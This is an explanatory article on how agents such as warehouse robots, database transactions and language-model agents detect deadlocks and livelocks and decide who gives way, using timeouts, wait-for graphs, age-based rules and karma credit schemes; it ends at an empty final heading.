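# Breaking deadlocks: when and how an AI agent should give way

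## What a deadlock is and how an agent can recognise one

A deadlock is a state in which each member of a group waits for another member to act, so that none can proceed. For example, two delivery robots are in a deadlock when they meet head-on in a corridor one robot wide, because each needs the floor the other is standing on and can't get it until the other backs out. Programmers encountered the problem in the 1960s, when operating systems began to run several programs at once on shared disks and tape drives. It has since appeared in databases, among mobile robots in warehouses, among driverless cars on streets, and among language-model agents that share files or bargain for their users.

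A jam is any situation in which parties block one another's progress, and a deadlock is one kind of jam. Usually one party has to make a concession, which means giving up time, position, a resource, or part or all of its goal so that others can move. To concede sensibly, an agent must first recognise that it is in a jam, and a robot in a corridor has much less information than a person looking down at the floor plan. Its sensors register that it has stopped and that something is in front of it. The obstacle may be another robot that is also stuck, a robot about to move off, or a trolley that a nurse left there.

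### Deadlock, livelock, starvation and stalemate

In a livelock, the parties keep responding to one another but none makes progress. This can happen simply because they all yield in the same way. Oracle's Java tutorials give the example of two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside to the same side, so they continue to block each other. Two robots that meet in a corridor can also get stuck if each reverses out to yield, finds the corridor clear, and drives back in. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse transport, describes this kind of mutual retreat.

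Starvation occurs when one party keeps waiting while others go ahead of it. Suppose robots keep entering the corridor from the east, each close behind the last, while a single robot at the west end waits for a gap that never comes. Deliveries still arrive, so a manager who watches only the total will notice nothing wrong.

The corridor robots cannot drive forward whatever their owners prefer, but an agent in a bargaining stalemate is stuck only for as long as it judges holding out to be worthwhile. Suppose one software agent is selling a delivery slot and another is buying it, each on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Any price between $40 and $60 would leave both principals better off, but the seller has stopped at $58 and the buyer at $42. Either agent could end the stalemate at once by accepting the other's figure, but each holds out because it expects the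 other to move. If both corridor robots can reverse and each is programmed to hold its place until the other does, their deadlock over floor space is also a stalemate over who reverses.

The kind of jam an agent is in matters because the cure for one can cause another. Waiting may win a better price in a stalemate but achieves nothing in a deadlock. When two robots are deadlocked, backing up ends the deadlock if one does it but starts a livelock if both do. A fixed rule that eastbound robots go first ends the livelock but may starve the westbound ones. Engineers distinguish between safety, which means that nothing bad happens, and liveness, which means that something wanted eventually happens. Two robots that stand still forever are safe, because they never collide, but they have no liveness.

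### Four conditions, and what a concession does to them

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), a survey of the problem in operating systems, lists four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise. Each has a plain counterpart in the corridor.

- **Mutual exclusion.** A party needs sole use of a resource. A stretch of corridor floor holds one robot at a time.
- **Hold and wait.** A party keeps what it has while it waits for more. Each robot occupies its own stretch of floor while it waits for the next.
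- **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource away from the party that holds it. No crane lifts robots out of the corridor.
- **Circular wait.** The parties form a ring in which each holds something that the next one needs. The eastbound robot needs the westbound robot's floor, and the other way round.

Coffman and colleagues illustrated deadlock with cars driving round the four sides of a square. The car at each corner blocks the one behind it. The resource is road space, and each car must have the next space before it can leave its present one.

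Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, removing any one of them ends it. A porter who picks up one robot removes the "no preemption" condition, and a builder who widens the corridor removes mutual exclusion. The robots have fewer options. A robot that reverses out no longer holds floor while it waits, so "hold and wait" stops applying to it and the other robot can drive through. Cancelling the errand is not enough. If a robot drops its delivery and shuts down in mid-corridor, it is no longer waiting for the other robot, so the circular wait is gone, but the other robot is still blocked. A concession has to release what the others need, which driverless taxis fail to do when they stop in a traffic lane because they are unsure how to proceed.

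The same analysis shows how designers can rule deadlocks out in advance. Coffman and colleagues credit three methods to J. W. Havender, who worked on IBM's operating systems:

1. A task must ask for everything it needs at once, and starts only when it has it all. In the corridor, a robot would reserve the full length before entering. Resources then sit idle for long periods.
2. A task that meets a refusal must release what it already holds and ask again later for the whole set. This suits resources whose state a system can easily save and restore, such as a processor.
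3. Every task must request resources in one fixed order. If all robots have to reserve the west half of the corridor before the east half, whichever way they are travelling, no ring can form.

Mutual exclusion is the condition that designers can do least about. Two programs can read a file at the same time, but not while one of them is changing it.

Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971) sets out the standard exercise on deadlock, the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat the spaghetti. Each philosopher thinks for a while, gets hungry, picks up the left fork, then the right, eats, and puts both down. This works until all five get hungry at the same moment. Each then takes the left fork, finds the right one gone, and waits for a neighbour who is waiting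 for the next. All four conditions for deadlock now hold, so nobody can eat.

Dijkstra's repair adds a "hungry" state between thinking and eating. A hungry philosopher begins to eat only when neither neighbour is eating, and anyone who finishes triggers a check on whether either neighbour can now start. Nobody ever holds just one fork, so the ring of waiting philosophers that causes deadlock cannot form. Dijkstra immediately pointed out that a philosopher can still starve. The two neighbours don't share a fork with each other, so they can keep overlapping their meals, one starting before the other finishes, and the philosopher between them never finds both forks free. Dijkstra suggested adding a "very hungry" state to deal with this.

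### What an agent can give up

Some concessions require an agent to give up much more than others. Waiting requires the least, since the agent loses only time, and it works when the waiting agent isn't holding what the other needs. A robot still at the mouth of the corridor can let the other come out and lose perhaps twenty seconds. Once the two are face to face inside the corridor, waiting is no longer a concession because both are already waiting.

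An agent that lets another go first loses its place in the order as well as time. A robot that holds the next reservation for the corridor and gives it to another robot may then have to wait for a third robot too.

The next option is to release a resource and try again later. The robot backs out, loses the distance it had covered and re-enters when the way is clear. Databases do this routinely. When two transactions (groups of changes that must succeed or fail together) block each other, the database system MySQL undoes one of them. That transaction is called the "victim", the general term for the party that a rule selects to give way. According to MySQL's manual, even a correct application must be ready to run a transaction again.

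The agent gives up even more when it accepts a partial result. For example, the robot leaves its parcel at a desk at the near end of the corridor, or a purchasing agent settles for nine of the twelve items on its list. The agent gives up the most when it abandons the goal, because its principal then gets only the knowledge that the job failed.

This order is only typical. Coffman and colleagues noted that a system can easily take a processor away from a task by saving the contents of a few registers, but that taking away a tape in the middle of a file may be much harder. Where the task would lose its work, they noted, the penalty may be "effectively infinite". A robot towing six carts that it cannot push backwards may find it easier to hand over its parcel on the spot than to back out. Coffman and colleagues also thought that the penalty should depend on how long a task has been running and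 perhaps on its priority, so the same step can do much more harm near the end of a job than early on.

### Timeouts and wait-for graphs

The simplest way for an agent to detect a deadlock is to use a timeout. The agent records when it stopped, and if it is still stopped after a set time, it presumes there is a deadlock. It needs no information about other agents to do this, but without that information it cannot distinguish a deadlock from a slow neighbour.

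Databases therefore tend to wait a set time before checking for a deadlock. PostgreSQL's *Lock Management*, a chapter of that database's manual, explains that the server by default lets a transaction wait one second for a lock (the right to use some piece of data) before it checks, because the search takes a fair amount of computation and deadlocks are presumably rare. A longer wait avoids more needless searches but delays the report of real deadlocks. The manual advises a wait longer than a typical transaction, so that most locks are released before the search begins. A robot's designer could likewise set the wait above the time a robot ordinarily takes to pass through the corridor.

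The server then looks for a cycle in a wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each party to the party it is waiting for. The search starts at one party and follows the arrows. If the trail ends at a party that is waiting for nobody, that party will presumably finish and the queue behind it will clear. If the trail returns to a party it has already passed, the parties on that loop are waiting for one another and none will ever proceed. Coffman and colleagues used resources, rather than parties, as the points of their diagram. They reported that a loop is necessary and sufficient for deadlock when there is only one unit of each resource and the other three conditions hold.

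Deadlocks can be easy to detect when the waits are explicit. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a language model coordinates several agents, whose plans can contain steps of the form "wait until this teammate arrives". The software turns those steps into arrows, searches for a loop at every frame, and has the coordinator draw up a new plan if it finds one. Only waits for other agents produce arrows, so the search will not flag an agent waiting for an enemy that never appears.

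A loop is weaker evidence of deadlock when several units of a resource are interchangeable. For example, robots A and B might each occupy one of three identical loading docks and need a second, while robot C occupies the third and is about to leave. A and B are not deadlocked, because A can take C's dock once C leaves, then finish and free two docks, which lets B proceed. Coffman and colleagues gave an algorithm that works this way. It starts with the free resources, looks for a party whose remaining requests they would satisfy, assumes that party finishes and releases everything it holds, and repeats. The deadlocked parties are those left when no more can finish.

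Sometimes a party needs only one of several things, not all of them. A robot that could leave by either of two exits may still be able to move when the robot in one exit is waiting for it. It is stuck only if every chain of waits that starts with it leads back to it, a pattern graph theorists call a knot.

Searching for deadlocks takes time, so real systems limit the search. MySQL's *Deadlock Detection* states that a list of more than 200 waiting transactions counts as a deadlock, whether or not it contains a loop, and that the system undoes the transaction that was running the check. On very busy systems, operators may do better to switch detection off and rely on a timeout alone. Even a program that can see every lock therefore sometimes reports a deadlock that doesn't exist, because its search is limited.

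### Detection without a central view

A database on one machine can track every wait, but robots from three different suppliers cannot, and neither can databases spread over several sites. If each site sends its list of waits to the others, the joined lists can show a loop that never existed, because they date from different moments. Suppose one site records that A is waiting for B. A then gets its turn and moves on, and a second later another site records that B is waiting for A. The joined lists now show A and B waiting for each other. *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, describes this as the fault of Ron Obermarck's well-known method, which passes chains of waits from site to site.

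Chandy, Misra and Haas, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (1983), solved this problem using only short messages called probes. Each probe carries the names of the party being checked for deadlock, the sender and the receiver. For example, robot A might be waiting for B, B for C and C for A, with each robot in a different fleet that has its own controller.

1. A's controller sends B's controller the probe (A, A, B).
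2. B's controller checks that B is itself stopped, that B still has not given A what A needs, and that it has not already recorded A as depending on B. If any check fails, it discards the probe. Otherwise it records the dependence and, since B is waiting for C, sends on the probe (A, B, C).
3. C's controller makes the same checks and sends (A, C, A).
4. A's controller receives a probe that began with A and has come back to A. It declares a deadlock.

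When a robot starts to move again, its controller deletes the dependences recorded for it. A record therefore lasts only while the robot is stopped and the dependence is real, so a probe can return to where it started only if there is a genuine loop. No robot on a genuine loop can move, so every controller on it passes the probe along, and an enquiry that starts once the loop exists will find it. Chandy and colleagues proved both results, assuming only that messages arrive eventually and in the order each sender sent them. One enquiry takes at most one probe in each direction between each communicating pair, or 90 probes for ten robots all in contact. To limit the number of enquiries, they suggested that a party start one only after it has been idle for a set time, much as PostgreSQL does.

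For parties that need any one of several things, they gave a second method based on queries and replies. An idle party queries everyone who could release it. Each idle recipient then queries everyone who could release it in turn, and replies only if all its own queries have been answered and it has stayed idle throughout. If the first party gets a reply to every query, it is deadlocked. An active party discards any query it receives, so a single active party among those queried, directly or indirectly, prevents the first party from getting all its replies.

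These guarantees hold only if every stopped party passes the messages on. That includes parties that have crashed, so some other mechanism has to notice a crash and answer in the crashed party's place. The parties must also be right about whom they are waiting for. *A Theory for Deadlocks* calls distributed detection algorithms "curiously prone to errors" and attributes much of this to papers that define deadlock badly or not at all. It proposes defining deadlock by what an algorithm can observe, an approach that also suits robot programming.

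### Signs of livelock, and signs that come early

A wait-for graph can't detect a livelock, because nobody is waiting. The obvious sign of a livelock is a repeated state. If every party follows fixed rules and the whole situation, including each robot's position, heading and plan, is the same as it was a minute ago, they will repeat that minute forever. If the rules involve chance, a repeated state suggests a livelock but doesn't prove it.

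A check for exact repeats can easily miss loops among machines that move continuously, because a robot that returns to the same spot facing another way counts as being in a new state. *db-LaCAM* (2025), a motion planner for groups of robots, instead tracks each robot's estimated distance to its goal. If the distance goes from 12 metres to 9, back to 12 and down to 9 again, the change alternates in sign, and the planner treats the robot as livelocked. Attempts to fix a deadlock can also repeat. The thesis on mobile robots describes a loop in which reversing who waits for whom fixes one deadlock but creates a second, and fixing the second restores the first. A record of recent deadlocks and how they ended would reveal this loop, which a record of positions might miss.

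Software agents can also get stuck in a loop with no other party involved. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that scans the code of language-model agents for loops with no effective limit. An agent that has sent the same request forty times should rule out such a fault before concluding that another party is blocking it, because giving way will not fix its own code.

An agent can recognise some deadlocks before anyone stops. Coffman and colleagues plotted the progress of two tasks against each other and marked a region from which deadlock is unavoidable, even though both tasks are still running when they enter it. Two robots that cannot reverse enter that region once both have driven into the corridor from opposite ends, when they may still be thirty metres apart and moving freely. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) builds a similar check into robots that have no central controller. At every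 time step, before moving, each robot tests whether it and another are approaching the same gap so symmetrically that they would block each other. If they are, it changes its speed slightly. If the symmetry is perfect, one robot has to go at least twice as fast as the other for both to get through.

### When the other party's reasons are hidden

In a public building or an open market, an agent may have no graph to search and nobody to forward a probe. It must then work from what it knows about itself and what it can see others do. MySQL has a smaller version of this problem. Its main storage engine cannot detect a deadlock that involves a lock set by a different engine, so it has to rely on a timeout.

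An agent can tell a fair amount from its own motion. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) steers robots with a combination of forces and detects a stall when the forces sum to nearly zero, a sign that the demands on the robot conflict. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) looks for nearby robots that slow down together without getting closer to their goals, and for a robot that fails to reach the next point on its route within a time limit. It ignores both signs during a warm-up period, for a while after the last alarm, and when the robot is already close enough to its current target, which rules out the most ordinary reasons for standing still.

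An agent also knows what it is holding, and can draw a firmer conclusion from that. Every party on a loop of waits holds something that another party on the loop needs, so an agent that holds nothing anybody could need is not on a loop, though it may be queuing behind one. If a third robot pulls up behind the eastbound robot in the corridor, it is as stuck as the other two, but backing out will not free them unless it is also blocking the robot that has to reverse. It can reasonably make room and let another robot make the main concession.

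When the agent is in somebody's way, it can make a small, reversible concession to test whether they are waiting for it to move. Suppose the eastbound robot backs up half a metre. If the westbound robot moves forward into the gap, it was waiting for that space, and a full retreat will probably let it through. If it stays put, it may have broken down, or it may be waiting for a lift door or an instruction from its operator. Asking is even easier when the agent has a way to ask and a reason to believe the answer.

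An agent cannot always be certain whether it is in a deadlock. Chandy and colleagues considered a party waiting for a message that another party will send when it finishes computing. Knowing whether the message will ever come requires knowing whether the computation ever ends, which is the halting problem, and no general procedure can solve it. They therefore defined deadlock to exclude a party that waits for an active one. This definition may not help a robot facing a silent machine, because the robot may be unable to tell whether the machine is active. A general standstill also does not prove that there is a loop. *DPBench* (2026), which has language models play the dining philosophers, found models that waited by default without the classic ring of held forks.

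### How often an alarm is real

Deadlocks are rare and delays are common, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seems accurate. Suppose a robot stops 10,000 times in a year, and 100 of those stops are deadlocks while the other 9,900 are ordinary delays. Its detector raises an alarm whenever a stop outlasts a timeout. If all the deadlocks and 5% of the delays outlast it, the detector raises 595 alarms, of which 495 are false and only 100, about 1 in 6, signal real deadlocks.

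If *p* is the share of stops that are deadlocks and *f* is the share of ordinary delays that outlast the timeout, the share of alarms that are real is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and the same timeout, the share of real alarms falls to about 1 in 50. A timeout that works well in a crowded warehouse may therefore be nearly useless in a quiet one, where a smaller share of stops are deadlocks.

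A second check can help a lot, but how much depends on whether it brings new evidence. The table continues the example with 100 true deadlocks, on the assumption that every method detects all of them.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout alone | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Longer timeout, which 1% of ordinary delays outlast | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Timeout, then a second look that clears half the false alarms | 100 | 248 | 29% |
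| Timeout, then a check that clears 95% of the false alarms | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Timeout, then an exact search for a loop | 100 | 0 | 100% |

An agent might get the result in the 29% row if it only looks again at the same evidence. A delay that has already outlasted the timeout is likely to be a long one, such as a trolley being unloaded, and the robot will still be standing there a few seconds later. A check on something different, such as whether the other robot moves up when this one backs off, can rule out far more false alarms. Real checks also miss some deadlocks, but a deadlock does not go away by itself, so the agent can run the check again a minute later and will probably catch it.

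How sure an agent needs to be that it is in a deadlock depends on what it would give up to break it. Suppose that leaving a true deadlock alone would waste an hour. If there is a 1 in 6 chance that the alarm is right, acting on it saves ten minutes on average, so a robot can justify a thirty-second retreat on the timeout alone. Abandoning a delivery that took forty minutes to prepare isn't justified at that probability, but it is at 80%, when the average saving is 48 minutes. An agent can therefore make small concessions after the first alarm, but should wait for the second check before making large ones.

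That calculation assumes that only the agent is deciding. In a real deadlock the other robot is also timing its wait, and with the probe method, several parties on the same loop may detect the deadlock at almost the same time. Each would be right to conclude that somebody should reverse. If they all reverse, they clear the corridor, drive back in and block each other again, which turns the deadlock into a livelock.

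## Rules that name who must give way

Two robots may both know that one of them must reverse but not which one. A rule they both already follow can decide this without negotiation. Some rules fix the order in which parties may request resources. Others compare what each party would lose, how long it has waited, or how often it has already given way. The choice of rule affects how much work the group loses and whether the same party keeps losing its work.

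### A fixed order for taking resources

The fixed request order that Havender proposed for IBM's operating systems prevents deadlocks, so nobody has to back out of one. Designers number the resources, and each party may request only a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. In a deadlock, the parties form a ring in which each waits for a resource that the next one holds. Under this rule, the numbers of those resources would have to keep rising around the ring and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

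The dining philosophers can use this rule if they number their forks from 1 to 5 and always pick up the lower number first. Four of them reach for the left fork first, but the fifth sits between forks 5 and 1 and reaches for the right. If everyone gets hungry at once, two philosophers want fork 1, and the slower one waits empty-handed, which leaves a fork free so that another philosopher can eat.

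A fixed order for acquiring resources is easy to break by accident. Havender's *Avoiding deadlock in multitasking systems* (1968) describes the program that started jobs on IBM's System/360 computers. For each step of a job, the program needed devices, such as tape drives, and a region of main memory. Acquiring devices before memory seemed safe at first, because every copy of the program would follow the same order. But the routine that acquired devices for a job's second step ran inside the memory region left over from the first. From then on, the program held memory while it asked for devices, which reversed the order. The final design acquired data files first, then memory, then devices.

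A party can follow a fixed order only if it knows in advance what it will need. *Design Principles for Scaling Multi-core OLTP Under High Contention* (2015), which compares locking methods in databases, notes that ordered locking has to analyse what each transaction will read and write before it starts. A fixed order also doesn't shorten queues. *Brook-2PL* (2025) measured how transactions spent their time in a test modelled on a store, with transactions that added and bought listings. As more transactions needed the same popular record, those that took locks in sorted order ended up spending nearly all their time waiting.

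### Choosing the victim that loses least

Once a deadlock has formed, the obvious victim is the party that would lose least by giving way. MySQL tries to pick a small transaction, measured by the number of rows inserted, updated or deleted. *Improving High Contention OLTP Performance via Transaction Scheduling* (2018) tests a simpler rule, choosing the transaction most recently added to the wait-for graph. That rule needs no record of work done, but the last transaction to start waiting may be the one that has done the most work.

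A robot that backs out of a corridor loses the time it takes to retreat and then cover the same ground again. Suppose the corridor is 10 metres long and both robots travel at 0.5 metres per second. Robot A has covered 8 metres when it meets robot B, which has come 2 metres from the other end. If B backs out, it spends 4 seconds reversing and 4 seconds returning, so it loses about 8 seconds, while A follows it out and loses no time. If A backs out, it loses about 32 seconds, so B should yield.

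That assumes a second of B's time is worth the same as a second of A's. If B is carrying blood to an operating theatre and A is carrying laundry, the rule should multiply B's delay by some weight *w*, which makes the weighted delays 8*w* for B and 32 for A. B should still yield unless its time is worth more than four times A's. With a weight of 5, the weighted delays are 40 for B and 32 for A, so A should yield.

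The comparison should count only what each robot would lose from now on. The 8 metres A has travelled matter only because A would have to cover them again. If A had a passing bay 1 metre behind it, pulling in and returning would take about 4 seconds, and with equal weights A should then yield, however far it had come.

Always choosing the victim with the least work to redo can starve one party. A robot that sets out from a depot beside the corridor will tend to meet others near its own end, so it will keep being sent back because it has less distance to retrace. The problem is worse in databases, where a transaction that has just restarted has done almost no work and is therefore chosen again in the next deadlock.

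### Letting the older party go first

Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proposed two rules in 1978 that avoid this by comparing only the transactions' start times. The system timestamps each transaction at its start, and the one with the earlier timestamp counts as older. *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design*, a Linux kernel document about locks in the core of the operating system, explains the rules' names by what happens when one transaction requests a lock that another holds.

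| Who asks | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| The older asks for what the younger holds | The older waits | The older "wounds" the younger, which must release its locks and restart |
| The younger asks for what the older holds | The younger "dies": it releases its locks and restarts | The younger waits |

Suppose a payment that began at 9:00 has locked account X, and a refund that began at 9:01 has locked account Y. Each now needs the other's account. Under wait-die, the payment waits for Y because it is older than the refund. The refund, being younger, dies instead of waiting for X, which means it undoes its changes, releases Y and starts again later. The payment then locks Y and finishes.

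Under wound-wait, the refund requests X and waits because the older payment holds it. When the payment requests Y, it wounds the younger refund, which holds Y. The refund has to undo its changes and release Y, and the payment finishes. The younger transaction gives way under both rules.

Neither rule lets a ring form. *Releasing Locks As Early As You Can* (2021) points out that under wound-wait, a transaction can wait only for an older one. Each step along a chain of waits leads to an older transaction, so the chain can never return to its start. Under wait-die, each step leads to a younger one, and the same argument applies. The system needs no wait-for graph or probes, because comparing two timestamps is enough. This is useful for a database spread over many sites, such as Google's Spanner, which uses wound-wait.

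Both rules also restart transactions that are not in a deadlock. If the payment in the example had never needed account Y, the refund could have waited for X, but wait-die would restart it anyway. *Design Principles for Scaling Multi-core OLTP Under High Contention* reports such unnecessary restarts for wait-die, but also reports that its check takes less work than maintaining a graph and stops a doomed transaction sooner than a graph search would.

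Wound-wait often causes fewer restarts. If the refund restarts and asks for X again while the payment is still busy, wait-die makes it restart again, whereas wound-wait lets it wait. Developers who added wound-wait to the Linux kernel's *ww mutex design* found that it caused fewer restarts when few transactions were competing, but that wait-die finished sooner when many were, possibly because sleeping transactions held more locks under wound-wait. They also noted that the code the kernel had been calling wound-wait was actually wait-die.

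Both rules lose time when many parties want the same thing. In the store test, *Brook-2PL* found that wound-wait lost a significant share of its time to abandoned work as well as to waiting. The paper's proposed protocol never aborts a transaction and spent 70% of its time on useful work, compared with an average of 41% for the other methods.

Handling deadlocks takes time too. *Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention* (2026) tested a database in which every order and payment used the same warehouse record. In two earlier systems, handling deadlocks took longer as more transactions requested that record, and the delays accumulated along the queue. A new design that kept deadlock handling out of lock acquisition cut lock waiting time by 73% and 76%.

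For robots without a common controller, wait-die has a practical advantage over wound-wait. Under wait-die, a younger robot that meets an older one only has to compare timestamps and reverse. Under wound-wait, the older robot has to get the younger one to release its floor space, which is difficult if the younger robot belongs to another company.

### Priority that grows with waiting time

An age rule prevents starvation only if a transaction keeps its original timestamp when it restarts. The transactions ahead of it then gradually finish until it is the oldest, and the oldest transaction never has to restart because of a conflict. If it got a new timestamp each time, it would be the youngest after every restart and could keep restarting forever.

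Even so, being the oldest doesn't help a party that cannot hold its place in the queue. *Comprehensive Framework of RDMA-enabled Concurrency Control Protocols* (2020) describes a version of wait-die in which a waiting transaction repeatedly tries a lock stored on another machine. If the lock comes free between two attempts, a younger transaction can take it first. The oldest transaction never has to abort, but it may never get the lock. To prevent this, the old transaction raises a counter stored with the record after its first failed attempt, and younger transactions that arrive later must abort until the counter returns to zero.

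Designers can combine age with urgency by raising a party's priority while it waits, a method known as ageing. Suppose an ordinary robot starts with 1 point, an urgent robot starts with 10, and each gains a point for every minute it waits. An ordinary robot that has waited nine minutes has the same priority as an urgent one that has just arrived.

In general, a robot with base priority *p* that began waiting at time *s* has priority *p* + *r*(*t* − *s*) at time *t*, where *r* is the rate of growth. All robots gain priority at the same rate, so the order of any two never changes while they wait. Urgency is therefore equivalent to a head start, nine minutes in this example. Only urgent robots that arrive less than nine minutes after an ordinary robot can overtake it, so it cannot starve as long as each robot ahead of it eventually clears the corridor. A larger *r* protects ordinary robots better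 but shortens the head start. Some robot planners also let a waiting robot lend its priority to whichever robot is in its way.

### What the victim must undo or save

A victim often cannot simply let go of what it holds, because it may have left it half changed. Suppose a bank transfer takes $100 from one account and is then chosen as the victim before it can add the money to another. If the transfer released the first account at that point, other transactions would find $100 missing. The database therefore performs a rollback, which returns the data to its state before the victim began:

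1. The database stops the victim and reads its log, which recorded the old value before each change.
2. It restores the old values, starting with the latest change.
3. It releases the victim's locks so that others can proceed.
4. The program that sent the transaction runs it again, with its original timestamp if the system uses an age rule.

If another transaction had read the reduced balance, the database would have to undo that transaction too, along with any that relied on its results. Many databases prevent this by keeping changed data locked until the transaction that changed it finishes, which makes other transactions that need the data wait longer.

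Rollback is easiest when the victim has not yet changed anything. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a graphics task locks all the memory buffers for a batch of commands as a group. If two tasks deadlock while locking them, the younger releases the buffers it has locked and tries again. An agent can do the same by collecting every permission it needs before acting on any of them.

Some resources are unsafe to release partway through a job. Havender gives the example of a job that reads a data file in its first step, processes the contents over several more and writes the updated file in its last. If the job released the file between steps, another job could change it. IBM's designers therefore had each job reserve all its files before it began. For main memory, they had planned to copy a waiting program to external storage, which would have saved its work and freed the space, but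 this caused enough problems that they switched to acquiring memory in a safe order.

A victim may only have to go back part of the way. Many databases let a transaction mark a savepoint and later undo only what came after it. Similarly, a robot can retreat to a passing bay instead of leaving the corridor. Some actions, such as sending an email or handing over a parcel, can't truly be undone, so an agent should delay them until it holds everything it needs to finish.

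### Karma credits for repeated encounters

If robots A and B meet every day at the same point in the corridor, the rule that minimises total delay sends B back every day, so B bears all of the delay. A karma scheme records past concessions as credits, which a party earns by yielding and spends to go first. In most schemes, parties cannot buy or sell credits for money.

*Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to cars that meet in pairs at intersections. Each car bids some of its karma, and the higher bidder goes first and gives its bid to the other. The car that waited can then bid more at its next intersection, even against a car it has never met. The researchers simulated 200 cars over 1,000 time periods. Each car was urgent half the time, and waiting carried a penalty of 3 units when the car was urgent and none otherwise.

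The researchers assumed the cars were selfish and computed a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding habits from which no car would gain by departing alone. Cars that cared only about the present bid everything whenever they were urgent, which worked poorly but still better than choosing at random. Cars that valued each encounter at 85% of the one before it nearly matched a central controller that knew every car's urgency, both in average cost and in how evenly they shared it.

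*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) later compared two rules for who receives the payment. In its model, agents had an urgency of 1 most of the time and, rarely, 10. When agents ignored the future and winners paid losers directly, one agent at a time ended up with all the karma, and the scheme did no better than tossing a coin. Sharing the payments among everybody preserved some turn-taking, but it requires somebody to keep central accounts. When agents valued the future highly, both rules came close to the efficiency of a planner who could see everyone's urgency.

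Karma does not give extra turns to agents that are urgent more often. In one test, Elokda and colleagues made a tenth of the agents urgent half the time and the rest urgent a tenth of the time. The frequently urgent agents won about 44% of their encounters, while a planner that could see every agent's urgency would have given them 68%. This protects the others from an agent that treats everything as an emergency, but a hospital robot with many real emergencies will run short of karma unless the designer gives it a larger allowance.

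People bid less carefully than the simulated agents, but most still benefited. For *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups of 20. Everyone started with 9 karma. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random and privately told each person how urgent the round was for them. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the karma they had bid, which the software shared among the group.

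Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than random allocation would have given them on average, and the best group gained about 17%. When the researchers ranked participants by their gains, all but the bottom tenth did better than people at the same rank would have done under random allocation. Most of that bottom tenth had stopped taking part, so the software bid zero for them. The most common mistake was bidding too much in rounds that were not urgent. The gains fell well short of the theoretical best, but the participants were untrained and had ten seconds for each bid, so the result is encouraging for karma among ordinary users. Elokda and colleagues also cite a working example in the United States, where food banks bid "shares" for donated food and, at the end of each day, the system redistributes the shares that were spent.

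Robots can use karma without bidding. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2026), when two simulated warehouse robots have a conflict, each calculates the extra travel time it would need to avoid it. Each robot then adds its karma balance, multiplied by a constant, to that time. The robot with the lower total replans its route and gains karma equal to its extra travel time, while the other robot loses the same amount.

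With a constant of 0.5, the value that Riehl and colleagues chose, the rule would work as follows for A and B if they kept their balances between meetings:

| Meeting | B's total | A's total | Who yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | B |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | B |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Chosen at random |

If A yields at the fourth meeting, B has lost a total of 24 seconds and A has lost 32. Under the least-cost rule, B would have lost 32 seconds and A none, so sharing the burden adds 24 seconds to the total. In simulations, Riehl and colleagues found that deliveries took about as long on average as under other negotiation rules, and their times varied less. A much larger constant made deliveries slower. The robots also reset their balances to zero at each new pickup, so the results show that delay was spread more fairly among deliveries, but not that robots even out their concessions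 over weeks.

Credits work less well when their exchange rate is fixed. *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a karma scheme for shared computing in which users gain credits when others borrow their unused share and lose them when they borrow. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) object that one credit in that scheme always buys the same amount of computing, however badly a team needs it. Their paper, *Quota Marketplace*, studies how Google allocates chips for training machine-learning models.

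In one example, two teams share two chips over two days. One team has valuable work on the first day and minor work on the second, and the other has the reverse. Demand is equal each day, so the scheme gives each team one chip a day. If each team had both chips on its important day, both would get almost twice the value. Teams might learn to hide their minor needs to save credits, but chips could then sit idle.

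Google's system instead gives teams a budget of credits and resets the price of chips about once a minute to match supply and demand. Sivan and colleagues proved that no team in such a market can be made better off without harming another. The proof assumes that teams can predict their needs and future prices, and that no single team can move the price. The karma schemes with bidding also let the price vary, so the objection does not apply to them in the same way. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends bidding to many users at once, with every winner paying the lowest winning bid.

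### What every rule assumes

A rule can break a deadlock only if the parties share it. Suppose yielding would take A 32 units of time and B 8, and B's time is worth five times A's. If only A applies this weight, A compares 32 for itself with 40 for B and concludes that A should yield. B compares 32 with 8 and concludes that B should yield, so both reverse. If only B applies it, each expects the other to move and both stand still. Parties that use timestamps can fail in the same way if their clocks differ. They also need the same way to break ties, such as favouring the lower serial number.

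The rule also works only if agents report honestly. A can measure B's distance from the end of the corridor but not what B's time is worth, so B can send A back by claiming a weight above 4. Bidding with karma discourages false claims of urgency because a high bid uses up credits. The scheme for warehouse robots has no such safeguard, so a robot that overstated its detour would yield less often and collect too much karma when it did yield.

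The party that the rule selects must then comply. A database can undo a transaction whether or not the program that sent it cooperates, but one company's robot usually cannot make another company's robot reverse. Censi and colleagues suggest that cars could use blockchain technology to make bids and payments binding without a referee. That could enforce payment, but it would not physically stop a car from entering the intersection out of turn. A robot that has broken down cannot comply at all. If the rule selects B but B's motor has failed, A may have to spend 16 seconds backing out and then find another route.

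## Giving way when no rule decides

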